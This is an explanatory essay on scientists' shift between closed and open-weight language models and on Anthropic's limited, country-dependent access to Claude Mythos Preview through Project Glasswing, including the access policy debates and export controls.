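Research papers give some idea of which models people use when they have a real choice between closed and open ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search the full text of 21 million scientific articles and identify 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. It concentrated on papers that used only one family of models, such as GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, because a paper comparing many models gives little evidence of which one its authors prefer.

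GPT's share of these single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models reached 44.0%, and 61% of those were Chinese, mostly Qwen. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. Dunivin concludes that scientists' dependence on American providers is becoming more widely distributed but not disappearing.

The change was much larger in China than elsewhere. The table gives Dunivin's estimates for 2026, adjusted for differences between research fields.

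| Papers | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Scientists with no link to China therefore still used mostly closed models, and the open models they chose were usually not Chinese. These estimates are less certain than the overall shares, because Dunivin could identify the country of a first or last author for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. The study also doesn't give separate results for countries with and without chips, or for researchers who downloaded a model and those who used a hosted one.

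OpenAI can retire a GPT model that hundreds of papers relied on, but if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, a laboratory could keep using its copy and other people could repeat its experiments. The laboratory would still have to wait for somebody else to publish a better model, and it would know no more than before about the text Alibaba used for training.

### Who was allowed to use Mythos

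The strongest outputs may not be for sale. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and large American companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June the first group of roughly 50 had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

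On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was giving about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. They were in more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water and health systems. Access had previously been limited to organisations in the United States and Britain, according to NDTV Profit's *India Gets Access To Mythos AI Model As Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing*. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the new members included a few Indian organisations, but does not name them. NDTV Profit's *Select Govt Agencies, Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* puts the number at fewer than ten, from both government and business. India's central bank still had no access, according to its governor, Sanjay Malhotra.

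ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was not among the first partners in Project Glasswing, and the European Commission spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. No EU law required the company to give the agency access. *The Glasswing Trilogy*, a strategy paper by aieonme written from a Latin American point of view, complains that the first group included nobody from the region and argues that a private American company was deciding which countries could use a technology of great public importance.

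Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. It says it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect as many people as possible when few organisations can have access. But only about sixteen countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so an electricity company that serves only a smaller country would find it hard to qualify.

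Excluded countries still benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, a ministry in Bolivia can install the repair without using Mythos. The ministry gets no such help with a tax system that a local contractor wrote for it. Access to Mythos alone would not be enough, because the ministry would need skilled staff to check, report and repair the flaws, which Anthropic says is now the slowest part of the work.

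The June export controls also limited access by nationality. When the government began to relax them, it first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait for further talks.

Publishing the weights would remove these limits for both defenders and attackers, though mainly for those with enough chips. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools eventually. It wrote in June that many other companies would probably have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If one did, a country left out of Glasswing would get the model at the same time as its attackers, without the months of preparation that Glasswing's partners had.
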